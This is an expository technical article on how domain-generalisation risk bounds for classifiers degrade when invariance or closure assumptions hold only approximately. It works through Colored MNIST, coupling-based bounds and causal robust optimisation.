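# How guarantees for domain-generalising classifiers degrade when their invariance or closure assumptions hold only approximately

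## Domain generalisation guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a classifier on data from several places so that it predicts well on data from somewhere else. A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a patient's laboratory results, and gives a probability for each possible label. A *domain* is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, so two hospitals that record the same measurements from different patients count as two domains. The designers train the classifier on labelled examples from a few *source domains*, then use it in a *target domain* from which they have no data, not even unlabelled inputs. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) starts from the example of a rural clinic that has no data of its own and wants to use a diagnostic tool trained by well-funded research hospitals.

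A domain generalisation guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the classifier's expected loss in the target domain. It depends on a *structural assumption* about what the source and target domains share. Data from real hospitals and cameras satisfy such assumptions only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

### Risk and the worst case

The *risk* of a classifier $h$ on a domain $P$ is its expected loss there, $R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X), Y)]$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. Because the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, some theorems impose a *confidence floor* δ, which keeps every predicted probability between δ and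 1−δ. With δ = 0.05, the loss on any example is at most 3.0 nats.

The standard training method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the source data and minimises the average loss. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) grants that ERM is hard to beat if source and target domains are random draws from one population of domains, only the average matters, and nothing else is known about the data. Most work on guarantees does not make these assumptions and instead considers the *worst-case risk* over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible targets, $\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(h)$. Arjovsky acknowledges that one very noisy domain can dominate this maximum and hide differences between classifiers on all the other domains. Averaging over the possible targets would instead require a probability for each of them, which hardly anyone can supply.

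### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built the example that much of the field still uses. They began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 0.25, so the digit's shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time. They coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but reversed the colour with probability 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

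Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source, 90% in the other and 10% in the target. We call these the 80%, 90% and 10% domains. In the pooled sources, a classifier that uses only colour misclassifies 15% of images and one that uses only shape misclassifies 25%, so ERM favours colour. In the 10% domain, the colour classifier misclassifies 90% of images, while the shape classifier still misclassifies 25%.

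*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) simplifies the problem by replacing the pixels with two input bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. It describes each domain by how often each bit disagrees with the label, so one can calculate risks by hand.

### Why source data alone cannot bound target risk

Suppose the target contains some input $x^*$ that no source contains. Two targets are then possible:

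- Target A has the sources' label rule on every input the sources contain, and label 1 at $x^*$.
- Target B has the sources' label rule on every input the sources contain, and label 0 at $x^*$.

No amount of source data can distinguish A from B. A classifier that gives label 1 probability $p$ at $x^*$ has a log loss of $-\ln p$ there in A and $-\ln(1-p)$ in B. The larger of these is at least 0.693 nats, the loss from giving each label probability 1/2, so no classifier is guaranteed a lower loss on such inputs. A classifier with $p = 0.99$ has a loss of 4.6 nats if B is true.

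*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that success depends on similarities between the source and target distributions even in the easier problem where the learner also has unlabelled target data. Dwork and colleagues point out that having many sources need not help, since the sources may all be identical and quite different from the target. Without any assumption linking the domains, they prove a relative guarantee that their learner does nearly as well in the target as the worst classifier that does well on every source. If the sources are uninformative, one of those classifiers may be terrible in the target, and the guarantee becomes *vacuous*, meaning no better than what holds for every classifier in the class.

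A classifier can fail in the target domain even when source and target have a great deal in common. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, constructed a label from ten binary causes and one hidden noise bit. Another observed feature, W, copies the noise bit almost perfectly in both sources but is useless in the target. A classifier that uses the causes and W has an error rate of 1% in one source, 4% in the other and 49% in the target. A classifier that uses only the causes has an error rate of 20% in every domain. A third classifier uses a single feature that the label produces through a mechanism shared by all the domains, and its error rates are 3%, 5% and 4%. A stable feature therefore need not be a cause of the label, but choosing one requires knowing or assuming which mechanisms are stable.

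### The invariance assumption

The *invariance assumption* is that the label depends on specified features or causes in the same way in every domain. If $Z$ stands for those features, then $P^s(Y \mid Z) = P^t(Y \mid Z)$ for every pair of domains $s$ and $t$, while the distribution of $Z$ may change. In Colored MNIST, the assumption holds for shape, since a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in all three domains. It fails for colour, since a red image has label 1 with probability about 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the domain.

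The idea of using invariance comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) noted that a causal model's predictions remain valid under interventions on its inputs or changes to the whole experimental setting. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, searches for models whose predictions are invariant across settings, and with high probability the causal model is among them.

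That procedure needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, which pixels are not. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which learns the features instead. A network turns the input into a *representation*, a list of numbers, and a final part called the *head* turns the representation into class probabilities. The aim is to learn a representation on which a single head is optimal in every source domain. With cross-entropy, this amounts to having the same label rule, given the representation, in every domain wherever the domains' representations overlap.

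Invariance between sources gives no information about $x^*$ if $x^*$ occurs only in the target. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) therefore also assume that the sources together cover every value the causal features can take. They hold that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions for generalisation from a limited number of training domains. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) state that an invariant predictor, meaning one that is optimal in every domain, generally does not exist unless the features have been trained or processed for that purpose.

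A weaker version allows for causes that nobody observes. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) imagine panels of people answering moral questions. On every panel, a person's answer depends in the same way on the question and on that person's unobserved values, but the panels recruit different people. Suppose 90% of consequentialists (people who judge acts by their outcomes) answer yes to some question, and 20% of everyone else. A panel with 80% consequentialists then answers yes 76% of the time, and a panel with 20% only 34%. The rule for predicting answers is therefore invariant across panels only if it takes into account people's values as well as the question.

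### The closure assumption

A *closure assumption* restricts where the target's inputs may lie. Under this assumption, a stated operation on the source domains, usually a transformation or a mixture, yields everything the target can contain.

Transformation closure assumes that the target is a transformed copy of a source. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) fix a collection of maps on the inputs, such as rotations of an image, and let the target be the source distribution after any one of these maps, with every label kept. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim need only the *supports* (the sets of points with positive probability) to match. They use a *transplant*, a linear map on the representation that exchanges the part specific to one domain for the part specific to another. Closure means that a point has positive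 probability in one domain exactly when its transplanted copy has positive probability in the other. We can test this condition between two sources, but Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that we cannot test it between a source and the target, because nobody has seen the target's inputs.

Under mixture closure, the target is a weighted average of the sources, $P^\star = \sum_i w_i P^i$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) derives a risk bound for any such target. This assumption is useful because risk is an average, so a classifier's risk on a mixture can never exceed its highest risk on any one source.

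Chen and colleagues also adopt mixture closure, and argue that it is less restrictive than it looks because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. This defence is weak because the approximation result relies on choosing the number and position of the Gaussians freely, whereas the source domains are few and fixed. In Colored MNIST, every mixture of the 80% and 90% domains has a colour agreement between 80% and 90%, far from the test domain's 10%. Transformation closure does much better there, because swapping red and green throughout the 90% domain without changing the labels produces exactly the 10% domain.

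### What an exact guarantee states

Put the assumptions together with the source data, and some set of targets remains possible. This is the *plausible target set* $\mathcal{P}$. The lowest worst-case risk that any allowed classifier can reach over it is the *minimax value*,

$$V = \min_{h} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(h).$$

An exact guarantee bounds a classifier's risk on the target by $V$, provided the target belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove a theorem of this form for causal robust optimisation, a training game against the worst plausible target, and advise reading it as conditional.

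In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the minimax value depends strongly on which domains are assumed plausible. Under mixture closure, the best worst-case classifier is the one that is optimal for the 80% domain. It uses both bits but relies mostly on colour, and the minimax value is 0.415 nats. If the plausible set instead contains the sources and their colour-swapped copies, the minimax value rises to 0.562 nats, which is the risk of the best shape-only classifier. Averaged over the 90% domain and its swapped copy, colour carries no information about the label, so no classifier can have an average risk below 0.562, and its worst-case risk is at least as high as its average. The shape-only classifier achieves this bound because its risk is 0.562 in every domain of the set.

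| Classifier | 80% domain | 90% domain | 10% domain (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under mixture closure (shape and colour) | 0.415 | 0.308 | 1.169 |
| Best under colour-swap closure (shape only) | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Both theorems are correct, but the test domain is not a mixture of the sources, and the classifier with the lower guaranteed risk has a risk of 1.169 nats there, far worse than a coin toss. Using the larger plausible set raises the guaranteed risk by 0.147 nats, but in this case it lowers the risk on the test domain by several times that amount.

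### Measuring how far an assumption is from true

An assumption either holds or it doesn't, so describing one as nearly true requires a number that measures the *violation* and is zero when the assumption holds exactly. Three quantities from analysis and probability recur in these measures and in the bounds built on them.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance its input moves. If a head has a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving a representation by 0.05 changes the predicted probability by at most 0.1.

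The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If a distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and all of it shifts by 0.1, the distance between the original and shifted distributions is 0.1. Arjovsky's thesis applies the same reasoning to images. If a perturbation moves every image by less than some small amount, the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed distributions is also less than that amount.

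*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0.1 between the 80% and 90% domains, because the event "colour agrees with label" has probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, and no event has a larger difference. It is 0.8 between the 90% and 10% domains. Total variation does not depend on how far probability mass moves, so the shift by 0.1 in the Wasserstein example has a total variation of 1, the maximum.

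*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the target risk by the risk on a mixture of sources plus a Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance from the target to that mixture. When mixture closure holds exactly, the target is itself a mixture of the sources, and choosing that mixture makes the second term zero.

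Two quantities measure violations of these assumptions. The *displacement* ε is how far points in representation space lie from where exact closure requires them to be. The *label-rule change* η is the largest difference between domains in the probability of a label given the same features. For colour in Colored MNIST, η is 0.1 between the two source domains and 0.8 when the test domain is included.

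Arjovsky's thesis describes the field's aim as finding assumptions that real problems approximately satisfy and that still improve generalisation when they hold only approximately. The 2019 paper on invariant risk minimisation expressed the hope that, on data from an approximately invariant model, the method would return an approximately invariant solution. If this held in general, guarantees would show *graceful degradation*, meaning that the bound on risk worsens continuously as the violation grows. But such a bound can still worsen so steeply that it is vacuous at any violation met in practice, and some guarantees may have no continuous bound of this kind at all.

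## Bounding the loss when inputs or labels depart from the assumption

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a diagnostic classifier's risk is at most 0.30 nats at any hospital that satisfies a structural assumption exactly. At the hospital that buys the classifier, the blood analyser reads slightly high, and the doctors diagnose a few more patients as ill than doctors elsewhere would. This hospital lies outside the plausible target set, so the theorem does not cover it. But it is close to an imaginary hospital that has the same patients, a calibrated analyser and the usual diagnoses, which the theorem covers. If the classifier's loss changes gradually, its risk cannot differ much between the two hospitals.

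### Pairing each target with an exact one

The derivation has three steps:

1. Pair each target $P$ that the relaxed assumption allows with a target $Q$ that the exact assumption allows.
2. Bound the distance between $P$ and $Q$.
3. Multiply that distance by the most the loss can change per unit of distance.

The tool for the first two steps is a *coupling*, a joint distribution over pairs of examples in which the first example follows $P$ and the second follows $Q$. In the hospital case, a pair is one patient's record at the real hospital and the same patient's record at the imaginary one. Let $W$ be the representation, $Y$ a label that is 0 or 1, and $h(W)$ the probability the head gives to label 1. Under any coupling,

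$$R_P(h) - R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(W),Y) - \ell(h(W'),Y')\big],$$

because the average of the first loss depends only on $P$ and the average of the second only on $Q$. So if the losses within every pair differ by at most $c$, the risks differ by at most $c$ too. Two distributions have many couplings and each gives a valid bound, so it pays to find one whose pairs are as similar as possible. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance within pairs under the best coupling.

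### Displaced inputs

Suppose some coupling gives both examples in each pair the same label and puts their representations at most ε apart. The head has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and confidence floor δ. If the head gives the true label probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, whose slope has size $1/p$. This is at most $1/\delta$. Within a pair the representations are at most ε apart, so the head's predicted probabilities differ by at most $L_h\varepsilon$, and the losses differ by at most

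$$\frac{1}{\delta}\times L_h\,\varepsilon = \frac{L_h\,\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Averaging over pairs gives the first bound, $R_P(h) \le R_Q(h) + L_h\varepsilon/\delta$. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use this argument to prove their theorem on approximate closure.

The averaging step needs only the average distance within pairs, so a few points may move much further than ε if the others move less. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives the general version. Over all distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ of a given one, the worst-case risk is at most the risk on the given one plus $r$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant. For convex Lipschitz losses the two sides are equal, so no smaller multiplier works in general. A structural assumption usually rules out most of the distributions within that distance, though, and the bound can then be loose. (Whether it needs the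 full factor of $1/\delta$ is a matter for the section on constants.)

There is no such bound for the error rate. Suppose every example in $Q$ has label 1 and the head gives it probability 0.501. With $L_h = 1$, a displacement of 0.002 can lower that probability to 0.499. The error rate then goes from 0 to 100%, while the cross-entropy rises by only 0.004 nats.

### Changed label probabilities

Now let $P$ and $Q$ have the same distribution of representations, but let the probability of label 1 at any $w$ differ between them by up to η. Couple them by giving both examples in each pair the same $w$. If the head outputs $p$ at $w$ and label 1 has probability $q$ there, the expected loss at $w$ is

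$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

As a function of $q$ this is a straight line with slope $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. Since $p$ lies between δ and $1-\delta$, the slope is never larger in size than $\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. A change of at most η in $q$ therefore changes the expected loss by at most η times that number, and averaging over $w$ gives the second bound,

$$R_P(h) \le R_Q(h) + \eta\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

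If $q$ changes by η, the error rate rises by at most η, because the classifier chooses one label at each $w$ and errs there with probability $q$ or $1-q$.

Colored MNIST attains both label bounds, so neither can have a smaller constant. In the two-bit version, η for colour is 0.8 between the 90% and 10% domains. If a classifier gives probability 0.9 to the label that the colour indicates, its error rate rises by exactly 0.8 from the first domain to the second. Its log-loss risk rises from 0.325 to 2.083 nats. This increase is exactly $0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.758$, which is the bound for a probability floor of 0.1.

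### Both violations at once

To combine the bounds, change one thing at a time. First move each representation from $w$ to its partner $w'$ and keep the label, which costs at most $L_h\varepsilon/\delta$. Then change the label probability at $w'$ to the one $Q$ has there. The total is

$$R_P(h) \le R_Q(h) + \frac{L_h}{\delta}\,\varepsilon + \eta\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

Chen and Xia (2026) prove a more general form in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, for any loss that is Lipschitz in the label and in the prediction separately. They couple the inputs first, then couple the labels within each pair of inputs, and glue the two couplings together. For cross-entropy with a floor, their constants are the two derived here.

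In the combined bound, η measures the difference between the label probability at $w$ in $P$ and the label probability at a different point, $w'$, in $Q$. If η is instead known only for identical features, and the label probability in $Q$ changes by at most $L_Y$ per unit of distance, then the difference within a pair can be as large as $\eta + L_Y\varepsilon$, which is 0.06 when $L_Y = 1$, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05. The condition "inputs displaced, labels kept" therefore requires the exact assumption to allow a target in which the moved points carry their old labels, which makes it stronger than it sounds.

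The numerical example here and in later sections uses $L_h = 1$, δ = 0.05 and an exact minimax value of 0.30 nats. The multipliers are $1/0.05 = 20$ for displacement and $\ln 19 = 2.94$ for the label rule. The difference within pairs is denoted η.

| Violation | Added risk (nats) | Guaranteed risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| η = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.65 |

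A displacement of 0.01 changes a predicted probability by at most one percentage point, yet it adds more to the bound than a change of five percentage points in the label probabilities. This is because the bound is calculated as if the head gave every true label a probability near the floor, where the loss is steepest. If the true label's predicted probability is 0.9, a fall to 0.89 raises the loss by only 0.011 nats.

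The combined guarantee of 0.65 is also close to useless. A head that always outputs 1/2 has a risk of 0.693 nats in every domain, without any assumption, and with η at 0.05, any displacement above about 0.012 pushes the guarantee past 0.693. The guarantee on the error rate is even weaker. The classifier errs only when it gives the true label a probability of 1/2 or less, which means a loss of at least 0.693 nats, so the error rate is at most the risk divided by 0.693. This bound is 43% for a risk of 0.30 and 93% for a risk of 0.65.

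### Why the worst-case classifier inherits the bound

So far the bound concerns one target, whereas a minimax guarantee concerns the worst one. Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the plausible target set under the exact assumption, $\mathcal{P}_{\varepsilon,\eta}$ the larger set under the relaxed one, and $c$ the total added risk. Each $P$ in the larger set has a partner $Q$ in the smaller set, so for any head $h$,

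$$R_P(h) \le R_Q(h) + c \le \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}_0} R_Q(h) + c.$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $P$, so the inequality also holds for the worst $P$. Now let $h_0$ be the head that minimises worst-case risk over $\mathcal{P}_0$. Its worst-case risk there is the exact minimax value $V_0$, so over the larger set it is at most $V_0 + c$. The best head for the larger set does at least as well as $h_0$, and the larger set contains the smaller one, so

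$$V_0 \le V_{\varepsilon,\eta} \le V_0 + c.$$

The designers can therefore train $h_0$ as if the assumption were exact, without knowing ε or η, and still have a guarantee of $V_0 + c$. The argument uses only the constants of $h_0$ itself, so if training produces a head with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 where the class allows 1, the displacement term halves.

If the pairing step leaves even one target in the larger set without a nearby partner in the smaller set, $c$ does not bound the worst case, however smooth the head is.

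### The classical inequality

Most earlier bounds descend from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabelled target data. Let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be a classifier's error rates in the source and the target, and $\mathcal{H}$ the class of allowed classifiers. Leaving aside the error from finite samples, their inequality is

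$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on the source and on the target. The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the smallest sum of source and target error rates that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach.

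The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that attains λ. The target error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds that in the source by at most half the divergence, and in the source it is at most the sum of their error rates. Together, these inequalities bound the target error rate of $h$ by $e_S(h)$ plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of the error rates of $h^*$ in the two domains. The proof therefore uses a reference classifier instead of the reference distribution used in the pairing argument. It needs no Lipschitz constant or floor, but the loss must obey a triangle inequality, as the error rate does and cross-entropy does not.

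Ben-David and colleagues proposed estimating divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. Estimating λ requires target labels. If λ is large, no classifier does well in both domains, so they conclude that training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

That conclusion is too strong for Colored MNIST. Let the 90% domain be the source, the 10% domain the target, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of all classifiers of the two bits. The shape and colour classifiers disagree on 30% of source images and 70% of target images, so half the divergence is 0.40. The best joint classifier is the shape classifier, which has 25% error in each domain, so λ is 0.50. The pairing argument gives much tighter bounds if we measure η only on the feature the classifier uses. This makes η 0.8 for colour and 0 for shape. Neither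 feature's marginal distribution changes between domains, so ε is zero for both.

| Classifier | Source error | Classical bound | Source error plus η | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both classical bounds are vacuous. Restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to classifiers of shape alone removes the divergence but leaves λ at 0.50, so the bound for the shape classifier is still 0.75. The dataset's designers flipped 25% of the labels at random, and the bound counts this noise three times, once in the source error and twice in λ.

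A less well-known theorem in the same paper is closer to the pairing bound. It replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' label probabilities, and the divergence with twice the total variation between their input distributions. If the input distributions are the same, the total variation is zero and the theorem reduces to the error-rate bound, with the average label difference in place of the maximum η. Ben-David and colleagues expected this difference to be small in practice and concentrated on the divergence.

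### Bounds that separate inputs from labels

Of the nine earlier bounds that Chen and Xia tabulate, seven contain a joint error term. Recent work tends to replace it with an explicit term for the label rule. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, did so with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $D$ is the domain, then

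$$I(X,Y;D) = I(X;D) + I(Y;D\mid X).$$

The first term on the right measures how much the inputs differ between domains, and the second measures how much the label rule differs. Dong and colleagues also show that the average risk of any single predictor exceeds that of using each domain's own rule by at least the second term. For colour in the 90% and 10% domains, weighted equally, this minimum excess is 0.368 nats. The best colour classifier for each domain has a risk of 0.325 nats, so a single colour classifier has an average risk of at least 0.693 nats, the same as a coin toss.

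For small changes, the unavoidable increase in loss is tiny. If two equally likely domains give label 1 probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525, the increase is about 0.001 nats, whereas the upper bound for η = 0.05 adds 0.15 nats. The lower figure is an average for the best predictor, while the upper one covers any head on the worst target. Still, the gap is large enough that a particular classifier could do much better than its guarantee.

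Chen and Xia found a flaw in the older label terms, which average the difference between the source and target label rules over target inputs. The source data don't determine the source's rule at points that occur only in the target, such as $x^*$ earlier, so the average can take many values. Comparing labels across a coupling avoids this problem because it uses each domain's rule only at that domain's own points. Suppose all source inputs are at 0 with label probability 0.90, and all target inputs are at 0.01 with label probability 0.85. The domains share no inputs, but ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05 are still well defined. Several couplings can tie for the smallest average distance, so Chen and Xia add a small penalty that makes the choice unique.

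Chen and Xia also computed the bound on real data. Using data from a contest to predict enzyme stability, they trained on 60 families and compared the bound with the test error on each of 120 others. The bound mostly lay just above the error, and they attribute the contestants' poor results to large differences in the label rule. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was looser but rose and fell with the test error during training. These results are encouraging, but Chen and Xia measured the shifts using labelled target data, which domain generalisation rules out. They also used absolute error, for which both of the loss's constants are 1. With cross-entropy and a floor of 0.05, the multipliers on the same shifts would be 20 and 2.94 times as large.

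Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, bound the risk on an unseen target by a weighted source risk plus four terms. Two concern features whose distributions vary between sources. The first measures how far apart the sources are, and the second measures how far the target is from a reference set built around them. The third term concerns features that look the same in every source and change only in the target, as when every source shows black cats and white dogs and the target shows the reverse. The fourth is the difference in label rules, which they say is usually zero because most applications assume the rules are the same, but a sensitivity analysis should keep this term in particular.

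Their theorem also requires the loss to be at most a constant $L$ times the prediction error. Cross-entropy, which they list as satisfying this, does so only with a confidence floor, because without one the loss is unbounded while the prediction error never exceeds 1. With a floor of 0.05, $L = 3.15$ is enough.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a bound with the same additive form, with one term proportional to the distance between environments and another to the invariance violation. It groups the violation with the estimation error, which is slightly misleading because more data from the same sources reduces the rest of that error but not the violation.

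Yeom and colleagues divide the shift the other way round, into a change in how common each class is and a change in what each class looks like:

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \sum_c |\pi_T(c)-\pi_S(c)|\,R_{S,c}(h) + L\sum_c \pi_T(c)\,W_1(P_{T,c},P_{S,c}).$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, $R_{S,c}$ the source risk on that class, $P_{\cdot,c}$ the distribution of its representations, $W_1$ the Wasserstein distance and $L$ the loss's Lipschitz constant. This division suits a disease that is more common in one region but looks the same everywhere. The probability of illness given the symptoms then changes, so η is positive, but the bound multiplies the change in frequency by the classifier's actual risk on each class, which may be far below 2.94.

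The absolute values still make the bound loose. Suppose two equally common classes have risks of 0.2 and 0.4 nats, and the harder one makes up 70% of the target. The true risk rises by 0.04, from 0.30 to 0.34, but the bound adds 0.12.

Yeom and colleagues then replace the Wasserstein term with an alignment loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the representation space, so that they can minimise the bound in training. The diameter alone already bounds the Wasserstein term, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions can never exceed the diameter of the space they lie in. Since the alignment loss and the scatter are never negative, driving the alignment loss to zero cannot bring the new bound below the one that holds without alignment.

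## A worked case: approximate closure in causal robust optimisation

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state a theorem of the form derived above. If their closure assumption fails by a distance ε, the minimax value rises by at most $L_h\varepsilon/\delta$. Their proof pairs each target in the relaxed set with a target in the exact set, so the theorem depends on that pairing. Checking the pairing requires knowing precisely what the exact set contains.

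### Inferring a hidden cause and predicting from it

Let $U$ be a hidden cause with $r$ possible values, or types. In the panel example a type is a combination of moral values, and the paper distinguishes 27 of them. In domain $s$, the probability of label 1 is

$$P^s(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_u P^s(u\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,u).$$

The first factor infers the hidden type from the input, a step Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call *abduction*. The second predicts the label from the input and the type, a step they call *deduction*. Only abduction may differ between domains.

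Source data determine the sum but not the two factors. The earlier panel, with 80% consequentialists, answers yes 76% of the time. A panel made up of 60% of a type that always says yes and 40% of a type that says yes 40% of the time would give the same figure. But if the first type in each account makes up only 20% of a new panel, the first account predicts 34% yes and the second predicts 52%. The adversary in their method searches over all the accounts that fit the source data.

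To make the search manageable, they read both factors from a fixed pretrained representation $w=\phi(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers:

$$P^s(u\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(A_s^\top w)_u,\qquad P(Y=1\mid x,u)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(D^\top w)_u.$$

Softmax turns $r$ scores into probabilities that sum to one, and sigmoid turns each score separately into a probability. The matrix $A_s$ belongs to one domain, while all domains share $D$. The paper supports this choice with evidence that pretrained representations often encode concepts linearly, but presents it as a working assumption that the evidence does not imply.

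### Transplants between domains

The transplant from domain $s$ to domain $s'$ is the linear map

$$T_{s\to s'}\,w = w + L\,(A_s^\top - A_{s'}^\top)\,w,$$

where the matrix $L$ satisfies $A_s^\top L = I$ for every domain, including the target, and $D^\top L = 0$. Moving a point along the columns of $L$ therefore changes its abduction scores and leaves its deduction scores alone. Multiplying out gives $A_{s'}^\top T_{s\to s'}w = A_s^\top w$ and $D^\top T_{s\to s'}w = D^\top w$. A transplanted point has the same scores in its new domain as the original had in the old one, so the two have the same label probability.

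Such an $L$ exists for typical matrices if the representation has at least $(K+2)r$ dimensions, where $K$ is the number of sources. With three panels and 27 types, that is 135 dimensions.

An example with one coordinate shows how a transplant works. Suppose there are two types of respondent, consequentialists and others, and each question has a position on a line. The log-odds that a respondent is a consequentialist are the position plus 1.39 in panel 1 and the position minus 1.39 in panel 2. For a question at position 0, consequentialists make up 80% of respondents in panel 1 and 20% in panel 2, so 76% say yes in panel 1 and 34% in panel 2. The transplant from panel 1 to panel 2 adds 2.77 to every position. A question at position 2.77 in panel 2 therefore has the same log-odds, 1.39, as a question at position 0 in panel 1, and 76% say yes to it.

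This rule is useful only if panel 2 has a question at position 2.77. Closure guarantees that it does, because under closure the transplanted support of each domain matches the support of every other domain. Every label probability in the target then equals one already known from the sources at some other point.

Under Definition A.6 in the paper's appendix, a target belongs to the plausible target set if there are matrices $A_1,\dots,A_K,A_\star,D,L$ that satisfy seven conditions. The matrices must have norms of at most a constant $B$, reproduce the label probabilities of every source exactly, and satisfy the equations for $L$ and the closure condition. The target's labels must follow $A_\star$ and $D$ at every point. Its support must equal that of the real target, though the adversary can distribute probability freely over those points. The conditions on labels and support cause most of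 the problems discussed below.

### The game and the exact theorem

*Causal robust optimisation* (CRO) is the method that looks for the best worst-case classifier over this set. Jalaldoust and colleagues introduced it for problems in which the designers can draw a causal diagram, and the later paper replaces the diagram with transplants. A learner and an adversary take turns:

1. The adversary looks for the plausible target on which the current classifier has the highest risk.
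2. It adds that target to a collection.
3. The learner picks the classifier whose highest risk over the collection is lowest.

In the earlier version, on Colored MNIST, the adversary's first target happened to link green almost perfectly with label 1, so the learner relied on colour. The adversary then added a target with the link reversed. With both targets in the collection, colour was useless, so the learner used shape instead, with a worst-case error of about 25%.

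The transplant version searches over $L$, the $A$ matrices and a candidate target head. It maximises the classifier's risk minus two penalties, one for fitting the source labels badly and one for violating closure between sources. The closure penalty is the sum, over all pairs of sources, of the greatest distance from a transplanted point of one source to the nearest point of the other.

Theorem 3.7 assumes infinite data from every source and searches that always find the global optimum. It also assumes the hidden-cause structure, finite support, invariant deduction, the linear readouts, and closure for both the sources and the target. Under these conditions, CRO stops after finitely many rounds for any tolerance $\tau>0$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the worst-case risk of the classifier it returns approaches the minimax value $V_0$.

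The algorithm can stop too early, a problem unrelated to approximate closure. It stops when the learner's highest risk over the collection changes by at most $\tau$ from one round to the next. Suppose there are two points, $a$ and $b$, and three plausible targets, each with nearly all its probability at one point. Target 1 is concentrated at $a$, where label 1 has probability 0.80. Targets 2 and 3 are concentrated at $b$, where label 1 has probability 0.95 under target 2 and 0.05 under target 3. If the adversary starts with target 1, the learner assigns label 1 a probability of 0.80 at $a$ and can assign it any probability at $b$, such as 0.05.

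| Classifier (probability at $a$, at $b$) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (0.80, 0.05) | 0.50 | 2.85 | 0.20 |
| After round 2 (0.80, 0.95) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.85 |
| Minimax (0.80, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In round 2 the adversary adds target 2 and the learner corrects $b$. The learner's highest risk over the collection is 0.50 nats after each round, so the game stops at any tolerance. The classifier it returns has a risk of 2.85 nats on target 3, compared with a minimax value of 0.69. The convergence proof fails here because it relies on an inequality under which the learner's update cannot lower its risk on the target just added, but this update lowers that risk from 2.85 to 0.20.

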